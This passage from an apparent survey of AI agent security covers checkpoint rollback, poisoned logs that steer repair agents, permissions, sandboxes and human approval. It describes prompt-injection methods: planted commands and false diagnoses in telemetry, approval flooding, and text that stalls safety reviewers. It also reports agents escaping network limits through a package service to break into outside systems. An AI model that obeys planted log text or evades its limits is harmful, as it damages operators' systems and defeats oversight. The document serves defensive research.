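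The reference number acts as an idempotency key, so it prevents a duplicate payment only if the agent reuses it. After a restore, the model writes the request again and may generate a new number, even with random sampling turned off. The bank then treats the request as a new payment. Ordinary software can prevent this by setting the reference number when someone approves the payment and keeping it through any restore.

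Ten trials are a small sample, and they used one model and simulated services. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of duplicates runs from about 69% to 100% for the restored agents and from 0% to about 31% for the others. The experiment therefore leaves little doubt that restoring caused the duplicates, but it doesn't show how often they would occur with other models or real services.

Zheng and colleagues propose two rules. The first is that a restored agent must not repeat an irreversible effect. A component between the agent and its tools would log each irreversible action and the response to it. If the agent requested the same action again after a restore, it would receive the logged response and the action would not be carried out again. If it requested something different, such as a payment to another person, the component would block the request until the agent explicitly started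 a new branch of work.

The second rule is that a used credential must stay invalid after the agent is restored. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use token. An employee could have the agent delete the data, restore the agent to the moment after the approval, and use the token again to delete another customer's data. This worked in both trials when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two trials are weak evidence by themselves, but the result follows from the design, because a token's signature remains valid after the token is used.

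ACRFence is only a design, and the experiments measured the problem without testing the defence. ACRFence would use a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing, and an attacker might be able to mislead that model. The server's list of used tokens does not have this weakness.

To solve this problem, the agent needs help from the outside service, such as support for idempotency keys. Changing the order of the steps is not enough. If the agent pays before saving a record, a crash in between leads to a second payment, while saving the record first means that the same crash leaves the payment unmade. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows and caused a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows, and recording first went wrong in 93.

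### What accidents already cause

A crash can cause duplicate effects without any attacker. Zheng and colleagues found complaints about all 12 agent frameworks and tools they surveyed involving repeated or leftover effects, including emails sent twice and repeated charges, although not every case involved a checkpoint.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with fixed programs in place of language models, so model randomness could not explain the results. After Khan killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as finished, but it did not do so when the agent had only paused for approval. CrewAI repeated completed work on resuming, although its documentation said it would not. A developer who moves an agent to another framework may therefore unknowingly change how many times the agent can make the same payment.

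Khan also found that one approval could authorise the same action several times. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, each usually carried out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process did so every time. Khan's repair records the approval as used, in storage that all the processes share, before any of them can act. Like the server's list of used tokens, this record prevents both accidental duplicates and deliberate reuse by a dishonest employee, as long as the rollback does not erase it.

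### What an attacker adds

Attackers can choose when a failure happens. Suppose that in an hour-long task, two seconds pass between a payment and the checkpoint that records it. A crash at a random time has a 1 in 1,800 chance of falling in that gap. An attacker who can make a service fail during those two seconds can make the restored agent repeat the payment every time. Attackers have the same advantage when they make a protective step fail so that an agent replans without it.

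Wu and colleagues demonstrated three consequences on real agent software, using test accounts and services. Hermes released a malicious project as verified. Cline set up email forwarding on a real mailbox when the user had authorised it only for a disposable one. LangGraph made two payments on one approval. The attackers needed influence over the agent's instructions or a service it used, but they did not alter a checkpoint or forge an approval. In the Hermes and Cline cases, a user also had to carry out the rollback.

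Other attacks need more access. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can replace an agent's stored memory with an older copy. In the paper's test, the memory listed an outside company as an authorised reviewer of software patches, and a later update withdrew that permission for confidential patches. After the attacker restored the old memory, the unprotected agent sent the company a confidential patch in all ten trials.

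Five existing defences also failed in at least seven out of ten trials. One signs every memory entry, but the old entries were genuine, so their signatures were still valid. Jin and colleagues instead keep a fingerprint of the latest state in a separate ledger on protected hardware. If the agent's memory doesn't match the fingerprint, the agent stops. This blocked the attack in all ten trials and made coding tasks take 2% to 7% longer. An attacker can still stop the agent by tampering with its memory, but can't bring back the old permission.

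### Rollback as a defence

Rollback can also undo an attacker's changes. This is especially useful for an agent's memory and instructions, because the agent needs write access to them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of altering an agent's memory file. The operating-system controls that blocked all six also blocked a legitimate update. An organisation that wants its agent to keep learning may therefore have to accept that some bad changes will get through, and be ready to reverse them.

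Using backups the agent could not reach, Chen and colleagues restored the exact earlier contents after all eight kinds of corruption they tested. Backups under the agent's own account also survived ordinary corruption, but not an attack that deleted the backups too.

Someone still has to choose a checkpoint from before the attack. *SafeHarness* (2026) proposes returning automatically to the most recent checkpoint when a detector confirms an attack. The system restores files and protected memory together, which avoids one kind of mismatch, and then reduces the agent's privileges until it has behaved safely for several steps. But if the detector is slow, the most recent checkpoint may already contain the attacker's instructions. With a checkpoint every *n* steps and a delay of *d* steps before detection, the chance of this is

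*d* / *n*

if *d* is no greater than *n* and the attack begins at a random point. With a checkpoint every ten steps and a delay of three, the rollback would restore the attacker's instructions 30% of the time. More frequent checkpoints make this worse unless the system also keeps older ones.

Jin and colleagues planted a malicious notice in a document that an agent read, then had GPT-6 Astra search the agent's history for the step at which the notice entered. The model identified the right step in all ten trials and raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. The system then restored the checkpoint before that step, which removed the notice. The attacks were not designed to evade detection, so the test doesn't show how well the model would find an attacker who adapts to avoid it.

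A restore also discards legitimate work done since the checkpoint, and it can't recall a document the agent has already sent. Rollback reinforces security by removing an attacker's changes from the state it restores, but only if the agent can't reach the backups and a clean checkpoint can be found. Rollback conflicts with security when it revives a withdrawn permission, makes a used approval valid again or erases the record of a payment. Keeping records of permissions, approvals and payments outside the restored state, and checking them before each action, removes much of the conflict.

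## Logs and automated repair

Jin and colleagues could trace an attack to the step where it began only because their system had kept the agent's history. Operators of large computer systems keep far more extensive records, called telemetry. Telemetry includes logs (text records of events such as errors), metrics (measurements such as requests per second) and traces (records of a single request's path from one service to the next).

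An online shop may run on more than a dozen services, so a fault in one often shows up in another. If the checkout page is slow, a trace may show that requests wait longest in the payment service, and that service's log may show that the service can't reach its database. Engineers rarely know in advance which records they will need, so they keep as many as they can afford to store.

Searching these records during an outage takes time, and companies have begun to give the work to AI agents. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, describe the usual sequence. An alert starts the agent, which queries the telemetry until it has a diagnosis and a proposed repair. An engineer or an agent then carries out the repair. Cisco has deployed a tool that administrators can ask about system performance, according to Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems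 Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025), and some tools of this kind make repairs automatically. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, criticise benchmarks for such agents for typically testing them on toy software.

### Text that outsiders can write

Automated repair relies on accurate telemetry, but even an accurate log contains text that outsiders chose. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) gives web addresses, email headers and attempted usernames as examples. If someone tries to log in under a name that doesn't exist, a good log includes the name, because an engineer may need it to find the fault. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that when a cloud provider records such details faithfully, as it should, it passes an attacker's text on to every reader of the log. When the reader is a language model, that text can act as a prompt injection.

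Security engineers have long dealt with log injection, in which attackers forge entries or corrupt a log's format, often to hide their activity. Strict formatting helps against that, but Pasquini and colleagues note that it doesn't help here, because the attack doesn't need to disrupt the format. The entry is also genuine, since someone did send the text it records.

A security control can work as intended and still pass an attack on to an AI agent. In August 2026 the security startup Tenet demonstrated this with a firewall that blocked a malicious request and recorded it word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the record and redirected the organisation's web domain to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten. That figure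 comes from Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents.

### Misleading telemetry in 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues tested an attack by someone who knows nothing about a system's internal design and can use only its public interface. The attacker gets text into the system's telemetry. This text gives a plausible but false explanation for a fault and recommends a harmful repair.

The researchers used three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. The repairs were adding a malicious source of software, returning to a version with known weaknesses, and weakening a configuration. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent produced the repair the attacker wanted. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1.

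The attack was least successful, at 82%, on a hotel-booking application. Its telemetry included text from outsiders only in the URLs of web requests, and URL encoding often garbled the attacker's message. What an application records, and in what form, therefore affects how easily an attacker can mislead the agent.

Conventional prompt injections, such as commands to ignore all previous instructions, never worked in a comparison test with GPT-4o. The agent identified about half of them as malicious and ignored most of the rest. The misleading telemetry gave the agent an easy way to finish its task rather than a command to abandon it.

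Agents also tended to add accurate details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software. Pasquini and colleagues warn that these details make the harmful repair look more credible to an engineer who has to approve it.

Both models were old by late 2026, and GPT-4.1's lower rate suggests that newer models may resist the attack better. Tenet's demonstration is more recent, but it tested a different attack.

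### Removing the outsiders' text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, keeps text written by outsiders away from the agent without trying to recognise attacks. Before the agent goes into service, the operator sends marker text through the application's public entry points and checks which telemetry fields it appears in. Outsiders can write to those fields, so from then on software replaces their contents with labels such as "User#12" before the agent reads them. The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that 500 failed logins used one name. People can still read the original records.

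No attack succeeded when the researchers repeated their tests with AIOpsShield. The defence had almost no effect on ordinary work. Across 12 fault-handling tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 with it.

Rewording an attack can get it past a filter, but not past software that removes everything in a field outsiders can write to. An adaptive attacker would need to find a field that the operator had missed. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because the operator can inspect the source code and the attacker usually can't. They acknowledge that some telemetry may have too little structure for the software to separate out the outsiders' text. The defence also doesn't cover attacks that arrive by other routes, such as through a malicious tool.

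The 12 tasks that tested ordinary work covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and an unregistered database user. Neither fault depended on what a customer typed. If a program crashed only on names that contained an unusual character, an agent that couldn't see the names would struggle to diagnose the crash, and a person with access to the original records might have to take over.

### LogJack

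*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on 42 sets of cloud records, such as logs and error reports. Thirty-two sets contained a planted command that looked like part of a repair, and ten were harmless. Each model worked on each set five times, and the test software intercepted the model's commands so that none took effect.

The first two columns of figures give the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one. One column covers trials in which the model was allowed to fix problems, and the other covers trials in which it was told only to report them. The last column gives the share of trials on harmless records in which a model allowed to fix problems issued any dangerous command.

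| Model | Planted command, may fix | Planted command, report only | Dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

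Recognising an attack apparently did not always stop it from influencing the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of the trials with planted text and in none of the trials with harmless records.

The harmless records included reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, with the steps they had taken. Llama often ran dangerous commands when given harmless records. Shah observes that an agent that carries out every command it reads in a log is dangerous even without an attacker. Getting the agent to treat log text as information rather than instructions would therefore make it more reliable and more secure.

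Commercial filters offered little protection. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters did detect the same planted text when Shah presented it without the surrounding log format. When Pasquini and colleagues tested detectors on their misleading telemetry, those from Microsoft and Meta missed every attack, and DataSentinel, a research system, missed 85%.

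Shah's agent could run any command, so the results are an upper bound for products with more restricted tools. Shah also wrote all the cases by hand and did not test any commercial debugging agent.

Agents that check outside code for security have a similar weakness. The AI Now Institute showed that an attacker can hide instructions in a software project that make the agent reviewing it run malicious code on the user's computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the July 2026 demonstration worked on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

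### What investigators need from a log

Operators need logs to detect and investigate attacks, so they can't solve the problem by keeping fewer of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that this need is greater with language models, because an attack on one may cause a failure that is hard to recognise without its context, whereas defects in conventional software typically produce clear symptoms. The Frontier Model Forum also advises organisations that deploy agents to keep audit logs, where appropriate, for investigating incidents.

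Intruders have good reason to tamper with these records. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of automated investigators, includes a condition in which attackers have selectively deleted logs to hide their activity. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs attacks from incomplete logs. When the researchers added forged network records, the share of its findings that were correct fell from 90.4% to 81.7%.

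One protection is to store records where neither the agent nor an intruder can change them, and to link them in a hash chain. Each record *r*ᵢ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Changing one record changes its fingerprint and every later fingerprint, but an intruder who could rewrite the whole log could also recompute them all. The system must therefore sign the fingerprints with a secret key or keep a copy of the latest one elsewhere. Even then, the chain shows only that nobody has altered the records since the system wrote them, so a record that accurately logs a planted instruction still passes the check.

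To deal with planted instructions, a log also needs to mark where each piece of text came from. The mark has to be kept separate from the text, because an attacker can write a false source into the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

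The same paper tested records with these protections in 240 simulated runs, half of which contained an injected fault, such as a forged source or a reused approval. A log of only tool calls revealed 17% of the faults and a standard tracing format 23%, while the full records revealed 98% with no false alarms. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so the 98% detection rate may be lower in real use. The records also cover accidental failures, such as a user's instruction that disappears when the agent summarises a long conversation.

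Some logging practices work well for accidental faults but poorly for attacks. For example, an operator may keep only a random 1% of traces to save space. That sample will almost certainly include a fault that affects 1,000 requests, but it has a 99% chance of missing an attack that needs only one.

### Separating diagnosis from repair

Tenet attributes its results to giving the same AI access to outside data and the ability to act on it. In *LogJack*, telling models to only report their findings stopped most of them from running planted commands, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. Removing an agent's tools for making changes is more dependable, because the agent then cannot run the commands.

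An agent that can only read may still mislead the people who rely on it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, attacks worked substantially better when a model summarised logs than when it classified events or recommended a response. A read-only diagnostic agent can also cause harm by passing false conclusions to a repair agent that trusts them. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, a diagnostic agent adopted the attacker's false repair as its own, and a coding agent then carried it out. The repair agent therefore has to treat a diagnosis based on outsiders' text as untrusted too, and it needs limits on what it may change.

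Logs improve security when they are complete enough, protected from tampering and marked with their sources. Automated repair depends on security, because anyone who can influence the telemetry may be able to influence the repair. Investigators need to see text from outsiders in the logs, but repair agents usually don't. AIOpsShield largely avoids this conflict by keeping the original logs for people and giving the agent a version without that text.

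## Permissions, isolation and human approval

A repair agent that acts on a false diagnosis can do only as much harm as its permissions allow. Limits on an agent's actions are the control most likely to work against both accidents and attacks, because they apply regardless of what led the agent to act. Human approval also works against both, but only if the person notices that an action is harmful.

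### Four ways to limit an agent

Suppose the user of the upload agent keeps the report in one folder and a confidential customer list in another. The agent might attach the customer list by mistake because the two files have similar names. Or an attacker might hide instructions in the report to make the agent send them the list.

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. If the agent can read only the report's folder and upload only to the approved service, it cannot send the customer list, whether by mistake or because of an attack.

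Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox with its own files and a restricted network connection. If the agent runs a command that deletes every file it can find, it destroys only the copies in the sandbox, whether the command originated with the model or with an attacker.

A reference monitor that checks each upload, as in ARGUS, blocks an unscanned upload whether the agent forgot the scan or obeyed an instruction to skip it.

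Information-flow rules govern where data may go, whichever tool moves it. They help when the agent has a good reason to read the customer list, perhaps because the report needs a total from it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a monitor that records which files each new file came from. If the agent writes file *z* after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the record *L* for the new file satisfies

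*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

so *z* inherits everything in the records of its sources. If the agent copies customers' names into the report, the report counts as derived from the customer list, and the monitor can block the upload. The record does not show how much the agent copied, however, so a report containing only a total would have the same ancestry. Someone has to define an exception for totals.

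Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on agents running two small open models. In 240 runs that contained an attack, the monitor reduced the number in which the agents carried out a forbidden action from 110 to 13. It also blocked some legitimate work, and the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. Against adaptive attacks prepared in advance, one of the agents carried out 12 forbidden actions in 120 runs, compared with 6 in the main test.

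### Treating the model as untrusted

An operating system controls which files each program may open, and a faulty or malicious program cannot change those permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the language model inside an agent like one of these programs, without relying on it to behave well. Natural-language instructions are ambiguous, and small changes in the input can change what a model does, so developers cannot depend on a rule that exists only in the model's instructions. The paper supports training that makes violations rarer, but argues that security should hold even when the training fails.

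Security then depends on the "trusted computing base", which includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. These parts must also be protected from the model, because a manipulated agent may try to alter them. The paper's requirements cover forbidden actions whether they result from an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective.

The paper sets out five principles and analyses eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. The last column shows how many of these attacks the paper's summary table links to each principle.

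| Principle | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data reaches only the places the policy allows. | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions it needs. | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, and nothing can bypass it. | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted parts. | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts or set policies badly. | 2 |

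Every attack violated at least two principles. The paper's written accounts include a few violations that its table omits. Adding them would raise the count to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance.

In one case, Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but allowed one common network command without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file made it leak credentials through that command. In another case, the coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so an injected instruction could make it add commands to the list that ran automatically.

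The counts describe only these eleven attacks. One researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported most of them, and many demonstrated data theft, which necessarily involves information flow. The analysis is also retrospective, since nobody added the missing controls to the products and repeated the attacks.

### Four open-source agents compared

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested the protections in OpenClaw and three similar assistants. They tried 16 attacks on each, either through a malicious Skill or by messaging the agent as one of its accepted contacts. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries.

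| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks blocked | Not applicable | Sandbox attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| NemoClaw | Sandbox around OpenClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 of 5 |

NemoClaw has more kinds of protection than Nanobot, but more attacks succeeded against it. Its sandbox mostly protected the host computer, as intended. But it did not separate the users and Skills inside it from one another, and all five attacks across those boundaries worked. IronClaw had few successful attacks partly because it lacks features that four of the attacks required.

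In all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data and make the agent send unauthorised messages. An honest mistake could cause the same leak, because the design did not separate users' data.

Pirch and colleagues mostly used recommended default settings, but they switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. Careful owners could configure the agents more safely, but the researchers argue that an ordinary user should be reasonably secure without expert knowledge. When they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, though some had to be reworded. This supports their view that the weaknesses lie more in the agents' design than in the model.

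### Choosing the right limits

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent may book a flight in the morning and edit a spreadsheet in the afternoon, and it may discover halfway through a task that it needs another file. A permission policy broad enough for every task gives the agent far more access than any one task requires, but a person or a program has to rewrite a narrow policy whenever the agent's needs change.

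Language models can help to write these policies, but they make mistakes, and a reference monitor would enforce a mistaken policy as strictly as a correct one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports predicting users' permission choices with 94.4% accuracy when the system was confident, and 66.9% when it had no history for the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a model to sort tools into categories such as spending money or deleting things. Under a simulated rule of "never", the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. The test included no tool descriptions written to deceive the model.

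A policy can also be correct and still too coarse. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action matched their request, not only whether the agent had permission for it. Information-flow rules can be too coarse because a language model mixes everything it reads, so the safe assumption is that each output may contain information from all of its inputs. After the agent reads a few confidential files, everything it writes counts as confidential, and the rules stop it from sending anything.

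Limits sized for accidents may be too generous for attacks. Suppose an agent may issue up to 100 refunds of $50 a day, and issues one in 1,000 by mistake. At full use, mistakes cost an average of $5 a day, so the cap seems ample. But an attacker who controls the agent can take all 100 refunds, or $5,000 a day. If the agent handles confidential data, a single permitted action may be enough to leak it.

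NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes a case of this kind, in which strict network limits slowed the company's security testers and stopped them from sending stolen credentials directly to an outside server. But the agents could still see the credentials and had to be able to talk to users, so the testers persuaded the agents to reveal several in the chat. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the agent's environment and issuing short-lived ones for each task.

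Agents have also found such gaps without an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident during OpenAI's internal training and testing, when some of the models' own safeguards were off. The agents could connect only to a service for downloading software packages, but that service could make wider internet requests for them. They used it to get around the restrictions, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

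Some critics conclude that no outer limit will contain a sufficiently capable model. The paper argues that the limits in this case were incomplete, because they covered direct connections but not the shared service. That explains the incident but does not show that developers can find every such route in advance. A stronger argument for outer limits is that improvements to them accumulate. If a developer removes a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything the policy previously blocked stays blocked. Retraining a model to resist one attack, by contrast, may make it more vulnerable to another.

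### Approval as a backstop against mistakes

When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow an action, many systems leave the decision to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 commercial systems request human approval, most of them before every command or external call.

Yan's main experiment tested how well people catch an agent's unrequested actions when nobody is attacking. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

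People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones and 94% of the necessary ones. The first figure falls to 32% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many users might welcome. Approval therefore stopped most unwanted actions and few necessary ones, which makes it useful as a backstop.

Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This does not prove that setting rules made people more lenient, because they were asked only about the kinds of action they had not already allowed or banned. But the rules were not the firm limit they seemed to be, and participants felt as much in control as the others.

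Outside experiments, people often stop checking what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request did not make the effect clear; some involved both. Because the reports cover only failures, we cannot use them to estimate how often approval prevents an accident.

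*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. Close review may not be enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that produced no visible error.

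### Approval under attack

An attacker can make a harmful request look ordinary. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are approved, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

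The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests of this kind and simpler ones, with 20 volunteers using each of four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
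| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The last display's advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the displays became fuller.

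Even with the best display, an attacker would succeed about one time in four. Three independent attempts would give a 56% chance of at least one approval. Real reviewers might do better after spotting the first attempt, or worse because attacks would be much rarer than in the experiment and reviewers' attention would drift. Reviewing 1,000 requests at 33 seconds each would also take more than nine hours.

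Approval is weaker still if the person relies on the agent's description of what it is doing. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and experts did worse in some scenarios. This figure is not an approval rate, because the participants were working with the agent rather than answering a series of approval requests. But it is a good reason to have the monitor describe the action instead of the agent, as Hossain and colleagues do. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

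An attacker can also wear down a reviewer by flooding them with approval requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this always succeeded against simulated approvers when requests were unlimited, and about half the time when they were limited. These rates may not apply to people. The paper also points out that approval protects only against the effects the reviewer is asked about, so reducing the number of requests helps only if the important ones remain.

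### Using safeguards to stop legitimate work

Attackers can also trigger fail-closed controls on purpose to stop legitimate work, as with Poland's radio-stop signal.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) demonstrated this in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, using models that screen requests for unsafe content. They made Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97% of legitimate requests by adding a short phrase to the template that a user's software attaches to every request. The attacker needed a way to change that template and, for this result, full access to a copy of the screening model. Llama Guard 3 is now an old model, so the figure may not hold for current safeguards.

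An attacker can also delay the safeguard's answer. Many agents use a second language model to review each action. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that text on a web page could make such a reviewer reason for far longer than usual. They tested a web agent on ten shopping tasks with a 30-second limit on each review.

| Condition | Tasks completed | What happened when reviews timed out |
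|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | No timeouts |
| Attack, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | The system blocked 34 of 55 actions. |
| Attack, fail-open | 6 of 10 | Actions went ahead unreviewed, including a purchase. |

Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from the completion rates, but the unreviewed purchase shows how an attack on availability can also bypass the safeguard. When several agents shared one reviewer, the attack on one agent also made the others wait about two minutes.

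Zhou and colleagues considered three defenses. A filter for suspicious text did not flag the planted text, which was fluent and resembled a normal safety analysis. A limit on the reviewer's reasoning still forces a choice between failing open and failing closed when the reviewer reaches it. The third defense is a more capable reviewer, but they report that such reviewers can reason for even longer because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. Their results are mixed on this point, since the attack slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of about 28 but the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of only seven.

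Another response is to use conventional software for checks that do not require judgement. The monitor built by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 24 milliseconds per check and made no calls to a language model, so text could not trigger lengthy reasoning. But it needed complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77%.

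Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This would let some legitimate work continue, but an attacker who can create many uncertain cases can overwhelm the reviewer. Operators can limit the damage by reserving review capacity for each agent and setting a fallback for each type of action, so that harmless steps continue while uploads and payments wait. No published test shows how well this works under attack. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that none of the defences it selected for study protected availability.

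### How each control relates to security

| Control | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Reinforcement | Removing an unnecessary permission limits mistakes and attacks alike. |
| Isolation | Reinforcement | The boundary contains both, if it also covers shared services and separates users. |
| Reference monitor | Reinforcement, with a conflict over availability | It blocks a forbidden action whatever the cause, but an attacker may be able to make it block legitimate work. |
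| Information-flow rules | Reinforcement that depends on security | They stop accidental and deliberate leaks only while labels and records are protected from tampering. |
| Human approval | Dependence | It catches many mistakes, but under attack it needs a trustworthy description and a limit on requests. |
| Language model as reviewer | Dependence and conflict | Outsiders' text can mislead or stall it, and either fallback then helps the attacker. |
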